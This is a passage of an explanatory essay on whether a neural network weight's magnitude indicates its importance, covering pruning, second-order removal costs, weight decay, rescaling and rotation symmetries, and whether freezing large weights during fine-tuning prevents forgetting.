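# Weight Size as a Guide to Parameter Importance in Pretrained Networks, and Whether Freezing Large Weights Preserves Knowledge

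## What is a weight's size, and what could it mean for a weight to be important?

A neural network is a computer model with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and by the end most are close to zero while a few are much larger. Engineers have long used this difference in size to decide how to treat each weight. They shrink a network by setting its small weights to zero, which is called pruning, and the share of weights set to zero is called the sparsity. To store a network in fewer bits, they round each weight to one of a few values, which is called quantisation, and they may keep the large weights at higher precision. When they train a network further on something new, some engineers hold the large weights fixed, hoping to preserve what it could already do. These practices all assume that large weights are important. Whether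 that's true depends a good deal on what "important" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Measuring size

A network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made of many units. A unit takes the values that the units before it pass on (their activations), multiplies each by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and usually puts the sum through some simple curved function. The weights between two layers form a grid, the weight matrix, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. Here is a tiny one, in which three units feed two:

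| | from unit 1 | from unit 2 | from unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to unit A | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| to unit B | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

If the three activations are 0.1, 1 and 5, unit A receives $0.2 \times 0.1 - 0.4 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5 = 1.62$, and unit B receives −0.55.

The magnitude of a weight is its absolute value, so the −0.4 in the top row has magnitude 0.4, and the largest weight in the grid is the 0.5. For a group of weights, the usual measure is the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The top row has norm $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16} = 0.6$, the bottom row about 0.67, and the whole matrix $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. For a single weight, the norm and magnitude are the same. Adding nonzero weights to a group increases its norm, so a large matrix can have a larger norm than a small one even if its individual weights are much smaller.

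Whether a weight counts as large also depends on which weights it is compared with. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that the top weights of OLMo-1B, a language model with 1.28 billion parameters, have magnitudes around 0.83, while those of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 1.20. A weight that stands out in one layer or model may be ordinary in another, and a method that ranks weights within each layer will choose a different set from one that ranks them across the whole network.

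### Pretraining, fine-tuning and forgetting

Training aims to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network's predictions are bad. For each weight, the computer calculates the gradient (the slope of the loss as that weight changes) and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) divides this process for a typical modern network into two stages, pretraining and adaptation. Pretraining trains the network on a huge general dataset. Adaptation then fits it to a narrower task, most often by fine-tuning, which continues updating the pretrained weights using the new data.

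The loss measures only performance on the new task, so a network can lose its old abilities during training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, define it as the rise in the loss on old tasks, and track it in practice through scores on general benchmarks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on facts about 200 invented authors. Accuracy on questions about those authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. The model's score fell by 19.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 9.4 on a test of following instructions, and by only 2 on a test of commonsense pronoun reading. Because forgetting is uneven, a single benchmark can miss most of it.

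Forgetting also depends heavily on how one trains. For every run, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, report the gain in accuracy on the new task and the change in average accuracy over a suite of old ones. They compared two ordinary fine-tuning runs that taught a seven-billion-parameter model to use software tools and differed only in learning rate (the size of each step) and batch size (how many examples go into a step). The gentler run ended 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. Gentle training doesn't always work this well. When Prashant and colleagues tried a small learning rate on their invented authors, forgetting shrank but accuracy stalled at 65.8%. Still, any proposal to prevent forgetting by freezing weights has to beat a well-tuned ordinary run, because almost any remedy will look good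 against an aggressive one.

### Three meanings of importance

The most direct way to test a weight's importance is to set it to zero, leave everything else alone, and measure how much the loss rises. For language models, the usual measure is perplexity, which reflects how badly the model predicts text. A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely options. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two particular weights in OLMo-1B, its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles rose from 13.09 to 47,951, and its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing most other weights has far less effect. Testing them all would take a separate evaluation for each of a billion weights, and the effect of removing several together still wouldn't simply be the sum of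 their individual effects, because two weights may each be able to compensate for the other's absence. Researchers therefore look for quicker ways to estimate importance. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) sorts the existing methods into those based on magnitude, those based on gradients, and those based on curvature (the second derivative of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weight changes).

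A different question is what happens if the weight moves slightly. *SPARS*, a framework for training a network on a sequence of tasks, is built on this idea of importance: *SPARS* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a small change in a parameter alters the model's output. This is sensitivity, and there is a fairly simple formula for it. Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, show that if the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ changes by a small amount $\Delta W_{ij}$, the network's output $f$ shifts by roughly

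$$\|\Delta f\| \approx \|J_i\| \cdot |\Delta W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|$$

where $h_j$ is the activation coming in and $J_i$ measures how strongly the final output responds to unit $i$. The weight's own size appears nowhere on the right-hand side.

The small matrix shows the difference. We can treat units A and B as the network's final outputs. Unit 3 has an activation of 5 and feeds A through a weight of 0.4 and B through a weight of −0.2. Setting the 0.4 to zero shifts A by 2, while setting the −0.2 to zero shifts B by only 1, so the larger weight matters twice as much on this measure. But changing either weight by 0.01 shifts its output by 0.05, so the two matter equally on that measure. The largest weight, 0.5, hardly matters on either measure because unit 1 has an activation of only 0.1. Deleting the weight shifts B by 0.05, and changing it by 0.01 shifts B by 0.001.

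People often estimate sensitivity with Fisher information, which for each weight is the squared gradient averaged over many examples. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) uses it to approximate how much the model's predicted probabilities change when a weight changes. The best-known use is Elastic Weight Consolidation, a fine-tuning method that adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2} F_j (\theta_j - \theta_j^0)^2$ for each weight, where $\theta_j^0$ is the pretrained value, $\theta_j$ is the current value and $F_j$ is the Fisher estimate. This penalty protects a weight of 0.01 with a high $F_j$ more than a weight of 2 with a low $F_j$. Jiang and colleagues point out a weakness in the reasoning behind the penalty: in a deep network, similar weights need not produce similar outputs, and quite different weights can produce the same output.

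"A small change" can mean changing every weight by the same amount or by the same percentage. Datta and colleagues use the same percentage, which makes the effect on the loss proportional to the gradient times the weight, so it depends on the weight's size. Hwang and colleagues also include size in their score, by substituting the weight's own magnitude for $\Delta W_{ij}$. But changing a weight by its own magnitude toward zero removes it, so this kind of score is closer to an estimate of how removing the weight would affect the loss than to a measure of sensitivity to a fixed small change.

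The effect of removing a weight and the model's sensitivity to changes in it don't show what the weight is for, so finding the weights that hold a particular piece of knowledge requires another kind of experiment. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) took small sets of facts of the form "a house is a building" and searched the upper half of GPT-2's layers for weights whose removal would suppress those facts without affecting others. The search doesn't use weight magnitude. It trains a mask, which marks each weight to be kept or deleted, so that the model's predictions become uncertain on the target facts but stay the same on other facts and ordinary text, while deleting few weights.

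In the smallest version of GPT-2, the search selected about 1.4% of the weights it could choose from. Deleting them raised perplexity on the target facts by 591 from a baseline of 162, with almost no change on other facts or ordinary text. Deleting the same number of weights at random raised it by only 24 and did more damage elsewhere. When Bayazit and colleagues dropped the requirement to spare other facts, perplexity rose by more than 21,000 on the target facts, but also by about 1,700 on unrelated ones. The search had found weights that the model relies on for facts in general, and importance in that sense is much closer to how much the model's overall performance drops when a weight is removed.

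Deleting those 1.4% can be enough to suppress a fact even if the network also stores it in other weights. Repeating the search from a different random start gave a mostly different set. Only 3 to 4% of the weights picked out by either of two runs appeared in both, compared with a little under 1% for two random sets of that size. Deleting the sets from three runs together suppressed the facts several times more strongly than deleting any one of them.

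### Why size appeals, and what people claim for it

Measuring the effect of removing weights requires test data and many trials, measuring sensitivity requires gradients, and searching for knowledge-bearing weights requires a separate training run. If the aim is to protect what a model learned in pretraining, the natural data to measure on are the pretraining data, which companies rarely release. Ranking by magnitude requires only the weights. Liao, Meng and Monz (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning without Introducing New Latency*, chose magnitude over Fisher information because the latter would have required computing gradients on a large and often private corpus. They sorted the weights once to make a mask, which marks each weight as trainable or frozen, and used that mask for every later task. The share of weights a mask leaves trainable is called the update ratio. Fixing the mask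 in advance also saves memory, because the standard optimiser keeps two extra running numbers for each weight it trains and does not need them for frozen weights.

Cheapness is a good reason to want the criterion to work, and no evidence that it does. Two separate claims are in play.

Claim A is that removing large weights harms a network more than removing small ones. This is the working assumption of magnitude pruning. Liao and colleagues treat the smallest weights as unimportant because, they write, these contribute least to the pretraining loss.

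Claim B is that freezing the large weights during fine-tuning preserves old knowledge while the small ones learn the new task. A recent example is the optimiser NanoAdam, which *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) justifies by arguing that large weights are likely to encode critical features from pretraining. Liao and colleagues also rely on Claim B, but they ask whether the weights that matter most to the pretrained model might also matter most to the new task, in which case they should be trained rather than frozen. They hypothesise that the important weights carry a generic representation of language that serves new tasks best if left unchanged.

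Claim A does not imply claim B, though Liao and colleagues more or less infer B from A when they describe their method as pruning followed by fine-tuning. Claim A is about what happens when a weight is set to zero. Fine-tuning rarely takes a weight to zero and instead moves many weights a short distance each. Under claim B the weights that move are the small ones, so the claim depends on how much their movement damages the old abilities. In the matrix above, freezing the 0.4 that feeds unit A does not protect unit B from a change in the −0.2, and a small change to the −0.2 shifts unit B's output exactly as much as the same change to the 0.4 would have shifted unit A's.

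A success for claim B also would not show that size was the reason. Freezing nine tenths of a network by any rule leaves far fewer weights free to change, and that alone might preserve much of the network's knowledge. The fair comparison is with a mask that freezes the same number of weights at random.

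## When does theory say that a larger weight matters more?

Claims A and B both come down to how the loss responds when weights change, and for modest changes one approximation covers both. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\delta_i$, then

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. The diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of weight $i$, written $h$ from here on. An off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much a change in weight $j$ alters the slope for weight $i$. Claim A concerns changes of $\delta_i = -w_i$, and claim B concerns many small $\delta_i$ at once.

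### The cost of removing a single weight

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), used this expansion to shrink a network that read handwritten digits from postcodes. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where every gradient is zero, so the first sum vanishes. They ignored the off-diagonal entries, which amounts to treating each removal as independent of the rest, and all terms beyond the second order. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-w$, so under these simplifications removing it raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, while a small change $\delta$ raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$.

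Take two weights with very different curvatures:

| | size | curvature | cost of removal | cost of a change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| Weight B | 0.2 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Weight A is ten times larger than weight B, yet removing B increases the loss twice as much as removing A. Changing B by 0.1 increases the loss 200 times as much as changing A by 0.1, and this ratio doesn't depend on the size of either weight.

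Ranking by magnitude is therefore correct when all the curvatures are equal. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of pruning methods, describes magnitude pruning as this special case and calls the assumption somewhat strong. But the curvatures don't have to be exactly equal. Because the formula squares the weight, removing a weight ten times larger than another increases the loss more unless its curvature is less than a hundredth of the other's. So magnitude should be a decent guide when weights differ greatly in size, but a poor one when they are similar. This reasoning doesn't support Claim B, because the increase in loss from a small change of a given size depends only on curvature.

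The Elastic Weight Consolidation penalty has the same form, with Fisher information in place of curvature. When a weight moves to zero, the penalty therefore matches the increase in loss that Optimal Brain Damage estimates for removing that weight. Hoefler and colleagues note that the substitution is sound when the model's predicted probabilities match those in the data.

Le Cun and colleagues show that the curvature of a weight is the square of the activation it multiplies, times the curvature of the loss with respect to the receiving unit's summed input. Equal curvature would therefore require every unit to have activations of similar strength and to influence the loss about equally. In the small matrix example from the previous section, the activations were 0.1, 1 and 5. If the loss is half the squared error of the outputs, the curvatures within a single row differ by a factor of up to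 2,500. Removing the largest weight, 0.5, which multiplies the activation of 0.1, then raises the loss by 0.00125, while removing the −0.2 that multiplies the activation of 5 raises it by 0.5.

In the digit network, which had 2,578 adjustable weights, deleting weights in order of $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion did so much worse than either that its curve would not fit on the same plot. The predicted losses matched the measured ones until about 800 weights, roughly 30% of the total, were gone. After that, the terms left out of the approximation became large enough to make the predictions inaccurate. Le Cun and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to the deletion of larger weights, for which terms beyond the second order matter more. Deleting a weight changes it by its entire size, so the approximation is least reliable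 for the largest weights, which are the ones claims A and B are about.

The other part came from interactions between weights. Suppose two weights each have size 1 and curvature 1, and the off-diagonal entry linking them is 0.9, as happens when they have nearly the same effect. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.5. Removing both raises it by 1.9, almost twice the sum of the separate increases. But removing one and adjusting the other from 1 to 1.9 to compensate raises the loss by only 0.095.

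Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), built this compensation into a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. They keep the whole Hessian and ask how much the loss rises if all the other weights adjust in the best possible way. The answer is

$$\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the diagonal entry for weight $q$ in the inverse of the Hessian. With a diagonal Hessian this reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, and with equal curvatures as well it reduces to ranking by size. Hassibi and Stork report that every Hessian they examined was strongly non-diagonal.

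Hassibi and Stork compared deletion by magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They deleted a different weight under each criterion. After deletion by magnitude or Optimal Brain Damage, retraining could not bring the error back to zero. After deletion by Optimal Brain Surgeon, which also adjusts the remaining weights, the error was zero without any retraining. On other trained versions of the network, the two simpler criteria sometimes identified the correct weight, and Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. A nine-weight network has almost no spare weights, so deleting the wrong one is much more likely to cause permanent errors than in a model with a billion weights. Still, the result shows that ranking weights by size can lead to a deletion that later training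 can't repair.

### The best case for size: weight decay

The derivation so far assumed that the gradient is zero. In most networks it isn't, even after training has converged, because training usually includes some pressure toward small weights. The best theoretical argument for using magnitude as a measure of importance relies on this nonzero gradient.

L2 regularisation applies this pressure by adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ to the loss, while weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that the two are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) once $\lambda$ is adjusted for the learning rate.

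Suppose that training comes to rest at a point where the slope of the loss plus the penalty is zero. The slope of the penalty for a weight $w$ is $\lambda w$, so the slope of the loss itself must be $-\lambda w$. In other words, the loss would still fall if the weight grew, and only the penalty holds it back. Removing the weight changes it by $-w$, so to first order the loss rises by

$$(-\lambda w)\times(-w) = \lambda w^2$$

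Since $\lambda$ is the same for every weight, the ranking by removal cost is exactly the ranking by size.

A slightly weaker version needs no expansion. If a weight's trained value is the best one available with the other weights fixed, deleting the weight must raise the loss by at least the penalty that deletion saves, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. Otherwise, the total of loss and penalty would be lower with the weight at zero.

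This sets a minimum on how much removing a large weight raises the loss, but no maximum for a small one, so removing a tiny weight can still raise the loss a lot. With the second-order term included, the increase is $\lambda w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, and which term is larger depends on how $\lambda$ compares with the curvature $h$. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, removing weight A raises the loss by 0.24 and removing weight B raises it by 0.4004, so the ranking by size is still wrong. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the increases are 0.6 and 0.404, and the ranking by size is right. The order flips at a $\lambda$ of about 0.05.

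Weight decay also gives claim B a little support. It leaves the loss with a slope of $-\lambda w$, so shrinking a weight by $\delta$ raises the loss by $\lambda|w|\delta$ to first order, which is more for a large weight. With a $\lambda$ of 0.01, shrinking weight A by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0025, compared with 0.0005 without decay. But shrinking weight B by 0.1 raises it by 0.1002, forty times as much as for A. Growing a weight lowers the loss by the same first-order amount, so this contribution roughly cancels if fine-tuning grows as many large weights as it shrinks.

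The argument assumes that training reaches a point of rest, that all weights have the same $\lambda$, and that the first-order term is large enough to matter. These assumptions are demanding, and for some layers the argument fails outright. If a layer feeds directly into a normalisation step, which rescales values to a standard size, then multiplying all its weights by a positive constant doesn't change the network's output. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weights, so the products $g_iw_i$ add up to zero. At a point of rest they would have to add up to $-\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$, which is negative unless every weight is zero, so no such point exists. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, points out that most layers in the Llama 3 architecture do not feed directly into normalisation, so this problem affects some networks much more than others.

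The more common problem is the optimiser. Language models usually train with AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced. Its parent, Adam, divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so that all weights take steps of similar length. If one adds an L2 penalty to the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, and weights with large typical gradients get less shrinkage. AdamW avoids this by applying the decay separately, after the division. At rest, the divided gradient has to balance the decay, so

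$$\frac{g}{s} = -\lambda w \qquad\text{and the first-order removal cost is}\qquad \lambda s w^2$$

where $s$ is the typical gradient size for that weight. Size is no longer enough, because $s$ differs from weight to weight. A weight ten times smaller than another costs more to remove if its typical gradient is over 100 times larger. Loshchilov and Hutter prove the corresponding equivalence for an optimiser whose $s$ never changes, and they caution that it is only a source of intuition for the real one, which updates $s$ at every step.

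The square of $s$ is a rough proxy for Fisher information, and so for curvature. This means that under AdamW even the first-order term depends on the square root of curvature.

The argument would be weaker if the gradients stopped varying from batch to batch, a case that Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) work out in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. The typical gradient size would then shrink along with the gradient, until only $\varepsilon$ was left, a tiny constant that AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero. The result resembles L2 regularisation with $\lambda$ multiplied by $\varepsilon$. They note that GPT-3 and LLaMA both used a decay strength of 0.1, and a common value for $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$. With those values, the first-order increase in loss from removing a weight of size 2 is about five billionths, compared with 0.4 under true L2. Larger weights would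 still have larger first-order terms, but these would be negligible, so importance would depend on $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. Large models don't reach this state because real gradients are noisy.

Noise also gives weights some size that has nothing to do with what the network has learned. Suppose that the updates to a weight are random and independent of its value. At each step decay shrinks the weight by a factor of $1-\gamma\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, and the update adds something with mean square $\gamma^2C$. Chou shows that the two effects balance when the average squared size is about

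$$\frac{\gamma C}{2\lambda}$$

Chou derives this for whole layers, but the algebra is the same for a single weight. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and $C$ equal to 1, a weight that the data never pull in a consistent direction still has a typical size of about 0.04, which is larger than the 0.02 spread with which Kobayashi and colleagues initialised their language models. Differences in size among ordinary weights may therefore be largely noise. But a weight of 2 would be fifty times the typical noise level, and only a sustained pull from the data could keep it there. This suggests that size is more informative about the few extreme weights than about the rest.

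### How small changes add up

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so the effect of a small change to one weight is weak evidence about claim B. For example, a unit might have 1,000 incoming weights. A mask freezes the 100 that have magnitude 0.5, and the other 900, which have magnitude 0.01, are free to train. For simplicity, every incoming activation is either 1 or −1. If the signs of the frozen weights are unrelated to those of the activations, the frozen weights typically contribute about 5 to the unit's sum, positive or negative.

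Suppose each small weight changes by 0.01. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and the sum shifts by about $\sqrt{900}\times 0.01 = 0.3$. If each change has the same sign as the activation it multiplies, the effects add up and the sum shifts by $900\times 0.01 = 9$. This is nearly twice what the large weights contribute, even though the large weights have not changed. Deleting one of the large weights would shift the sum by only 0.5.

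Adding up the loss increases from each change separately would miss almost all of this effect. If the loss is half the squared shift, each change alone raises it by 0.00005, and 900 of these increases add up to 0.045. Making all 900 changes together raises the loss by 40.5, which is 900 times as much. The difference comes from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which Optimal Brain Damage leaves out.

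Gradient training tends to produce aligned changes. For a given example, the gradient for each incoming weight is the activation it multiplies times an error signal shared by the whole unit. A step therefore changes all 900 weights in proportion to the activations they multiply, which shifts the unit's sum as much as a step of that length can. This shift is desirable on the new examples, but it also affects old inputs to the extent that their activations resemble the new ones. If an old input agrees in sign with the new one at 600 of the 900 trainable connections and disagrees at 300, its sum shifts by 3. If it agrees at exactly half, its sum does not shift.

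So whether the old behaviour survives depends on how much the old and new activations overlap, how many weights move and how far each one moves, not on the weights' original sizes. Freezing the 900 small weights instead and changing each of the 100 large ones by 0.01 could shift the sum by at most 1, because fewer weights would move.

Leaving the large weights untouched does not by itself guarantee anything about the output. Freezing them could still work in practice, because fine-tuning might happen to produce changes with little overlap, or later layers might absorb them.

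### The same function with different weights

A more basic objection to magnitude is that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. The simplest case involves the ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the sum going into a ReLU is ten times larger, so is the value coming out. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 therefore leaves the network's output the same for every input. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) state the same fact for whole layers in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*.

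Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 0.3 and −0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.8. With inputs of 2 and 1, its sum is 0.1 and it contributes 0.08 to the next unit. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives weights of 3, −5 and 0.08. The sum is now 1, but the contribution is still 0.08. The outgoing weight has gone from the largest of the three in magnitude to the smallest, so a rule that freezes the largest weight would freeze it before rescaling but not after.

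Rescaling doesn't change how much removing a weight affects the loss. When a weight grows by a factor of 10, its curvature falls by a factor of 100, so $hw^2$ stays the same. But rescaling does change the sensitivity to a fixed change in a weight. Changing the outgoing weight by 0.01 used to shift the next unit's sum by 0.001 and now shifts it by 0.01. So the objection applies to unweighted measures of sensitivity as well as to size. Ranking weights separately within each row doesn't avoid it, because rescaling the sending units multiplies whole columns.

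Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, rarely use plain ReLUs, but their weights can also be rescaled without changing what the network computes. A typical normalisation step divides a vector of activations by its overall size and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. The next matrix multiplies the result, so one can multiply each of its columns by the corresponding gain and then set all the gains to 1. If two weights in a row are 0.5 and 0.05 and their gains are 0.1 and 3, the new weights are 0.05 and 0.15. Their order has reversed, but the network computes the same function. The overall scale of the weights can also be arbitrary. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) proves that, for a loss that doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by a constant, multiplying the initial weights and AdamW's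 learning rate by the same constant leaves the function unchanged at every step of training (with $\varepsilon$ set to zero).

Attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a text, contains pairs of matrices that act only through their product. The query and key matrices together determine how strongly one position attends to another, and the value and output matrices determine what information passes between them. In a standard attention layer, multiplying the query matrix by 10 and dividing the key matrix by 10 doesn't change the layer's output, and the same is true of the value and output matrices. But after rescaling the query and key matrices this way, ranking all the network's weights by size would put nearly all the query weights above nearly all the key weights.

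The most far-reaching freedom is rotation. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Rotating this vector mixes its entries but preserves its length. Once the gains have been folded in, the function stays the same if every matrix that writes to the stream is given the same rotation and every matrix that reads from it is given the opposite one. Two methods for compressing language models use this fact. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that some of its entries matter little and then removes them, while QuaRot uses rotation to spread out extreme values that would be hard to round.

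Rotation can eliminate a large weight. If a row of a matrix has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1 and the rest 0, a suitable rotation gives every entry a magnitude of 1/64, or about 0.016, while the norm of the row stays 1. This is a bigger problem than rescaling for any method that scores weights one at a time. Rescaling doesn't change the effect of removing a weight, but after a rotation the large weight no longer exists, and setting one of the new entries to zero is a different operation from setting any of the old ones to zero. Rotation changes Optimal Brain Damage scores as well as magnitudes.

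### What training does to the scales

However, training doesn't pick one of the equivalent versions of a network at random. One layer's weights don't end up a million times larger than the next layer's for no reason.

Du and colleagues explain part of this by studying gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Consider a ReLU unit again. Enlarging its incoming weights slightly and shrinking its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the two effects on the loss must cancel. It follows that the sum of weight times gradient is the same for the incoming weights as for the outgoing ones. Under gradient flow, the squared norm of each group changes at a rate of minus twice this sum. Both squared norms therefore rise and fall together, and the difference between them stays constant throughout training:

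$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(\|w_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{out}}\|^2\Big) = 0$$

A unit that starts with squared norms of 0.02 and 0.01 might end with 4.01 and 4.00. It could not end with 34 and 0.0064, like the rescaled unit above, because a gap that large would have had to be there from the start. Common initialisation methods produce small gaps.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives a more general conservation law of this kind from the symmetries of the loss, and shows that a network that starts with the smallest possible norm for its function keeps that property under gradient flow. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the balance between layers is exactly conserved when the activation function scales the way a ReLU does, and gives a formula for how it drifts otherwise. Real training, however, takes finite steps, and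 Du and colleagues' proof for finite steps covers only matrix factorisation with steps that shrink over time. Adam also divides each weight's gradient by a different number, which breaks the cancellation the argument depends on.

Weight decay also reduces existing imbalance. Under gradient flow with L2 regularisation, the gap between the squared norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights shrinks exponentially, at a rate of $2\lambda$. Among rescaled versions of the same unit, the penalty is lowest when the two norms are equal. For the unit with weights of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.8, the sum of squares is 0.98, and equalising the norms would lower it to 0.93. The version with incoming weights ten times larger has a sum of 34, so its penalty is about 35 times that of the original unit, although both compute the same function.

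Kobayashi and colleagues prove an equivalent result for the paired matrices in attention. In LLaMA 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, they compared the norm of each row of the query matrix with the norm of the matching row of the key matrix, for the first attention head in every layer. The norms mostly agreed, as did those for the value and output matrices. They found the same in a pretrained vision model. They do not prove that the imbalance shrinks exponentially under AdamW, but it did vanish in a small transformer they trained, and faster with stronger weight decay. This is good evidence that arbitrary rescaling is a smaller problem for trained attention layers than the objection implies. Normalisation gains may be different, because many training recipes exempt them from weight decay, so decay would not be expected to equalise them with the matrices that follow.

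Balance applies to the norms of groups of weights, though, not to the individual weights in them. If a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing norms are equal, both reflect how strongly the unit acts, so a unit with large weights is a strong one. Zhou and colleagues rely on this in their theoretical argument for NanoAdam, where training the smallest weights in each layer stands in for training the weakest unit. But a strong unit can have some tiny incoming weights, and balance doesn't imply that those weights are unimportant.

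Balancing also doesn't determine the rotation. The L2 penalty depends only on the sum of squared weights, which rotation preserves, so weight decay doesn't favour any rotation over another. Under gradient flow, a rotated starting point leads to the same trained network in rotated form. Adam, by contrast, scales the update to each weight separately, so its path depends on the orientation of the residual stream. Training with Adam therefore favours some rotations over others, but this preference comes from the optimiser and may be unrelated to which weights matter.

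Size has a much clearer meaning for the directions in which a matrix acts, whose strengths (called singular values) stay the same under rotation. Kobayashi and colleagues analyse a network of two linear layers trained with L2 regularisation, on inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a direction has strength $s$ in the data, it has strength $s-\lambda$ in the trained network, or disappears if $s$ is no greater than $\lambda$. With a $\lambda$ of 0.4, directions of strength 0.6 and 1 in the data end up at 0.2 and 0.6 in the network. Removing them raises the loss by 0.10 and 0.42 respectively, and removing a stronger direction always raises the loss more. Claim A therefore holds exactly in this setting, where the inputs were chosen to make all the curvatures equal. But a strong direction needn't contain any large weights. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a direction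 of strength 1 can be spread so evenly that each entry has a size of only about 0.00024.

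## What does removing small weights show about where knowledge is stored?

Pruning tests claim A on networks with millions or billions of weights, but usually only half of it. Engineers delete the small weights and measure the harm, which can show that removing them does little damage. To show that removing large weights does more damage, they would also have to delete large weights, or at least the same number of weights chosen at random.

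### How magnitude pruning works

Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights in a trained network to zero until it reaches a target sparsity. At 50% sparsity, for example, the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes become zero and the rest stay unchanged. Some engineers stop there, while others retrain the remaining weights with the zeros held fixed. They may also prune gradually and retrain after each round, which usually allows a higher final sparsity.

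Weights can be ranked by size within each layer or across the whole network. Suppose one layer has weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next has 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Pruning the smallest half of each layer leaves two weights in each, but pruning the smallest half across both layers deletes the entire second layer, so no signal gets through.

Deleting the same share of weights from every layer can leave small layers with too few. VGG-19, an image classifier, has 1,728 weights in its first layer and 2.35 million in its last convolutional layer, so keeping 1.5% of each would leave the first with only 26. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found smaller working versions of this network by applying a single weight-size threshold to all the convolutional layers.

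### The historical case for size

Much of the confidence in weight size as a guide to importance comes from work on image classifiers in the 2010s. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) pruned and retrained AlexNet until only 6.7 million of its 61 million weights were left. Its error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 42.78% before and 42.77% after. They also reduced VGG-16 from 138 million weights to 10.3 million with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of the weights before accuracy fell.

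Han and colleagues ranked weights by size within each layer, but decided how many to remove by measuring how pruning that layer affected accuracy. They set lower pruning thresholds for layers where accuracy was more sensitive to pruning. Pruning left 84% of the weights in AlexNet's first layer and 9% in its largest.

One of the smaller pruned networks, which recognised handwritten digits, suggests why removing weights by size worked. In its first layer, small weights tended to belong to weak inputs. The surviving weights mostly came from pixels near the centre of the image, where people write the digits. Pixels at the edge are nearly always blank, so the data do almost nothing to increase their weights, and regularisation shrinks them.

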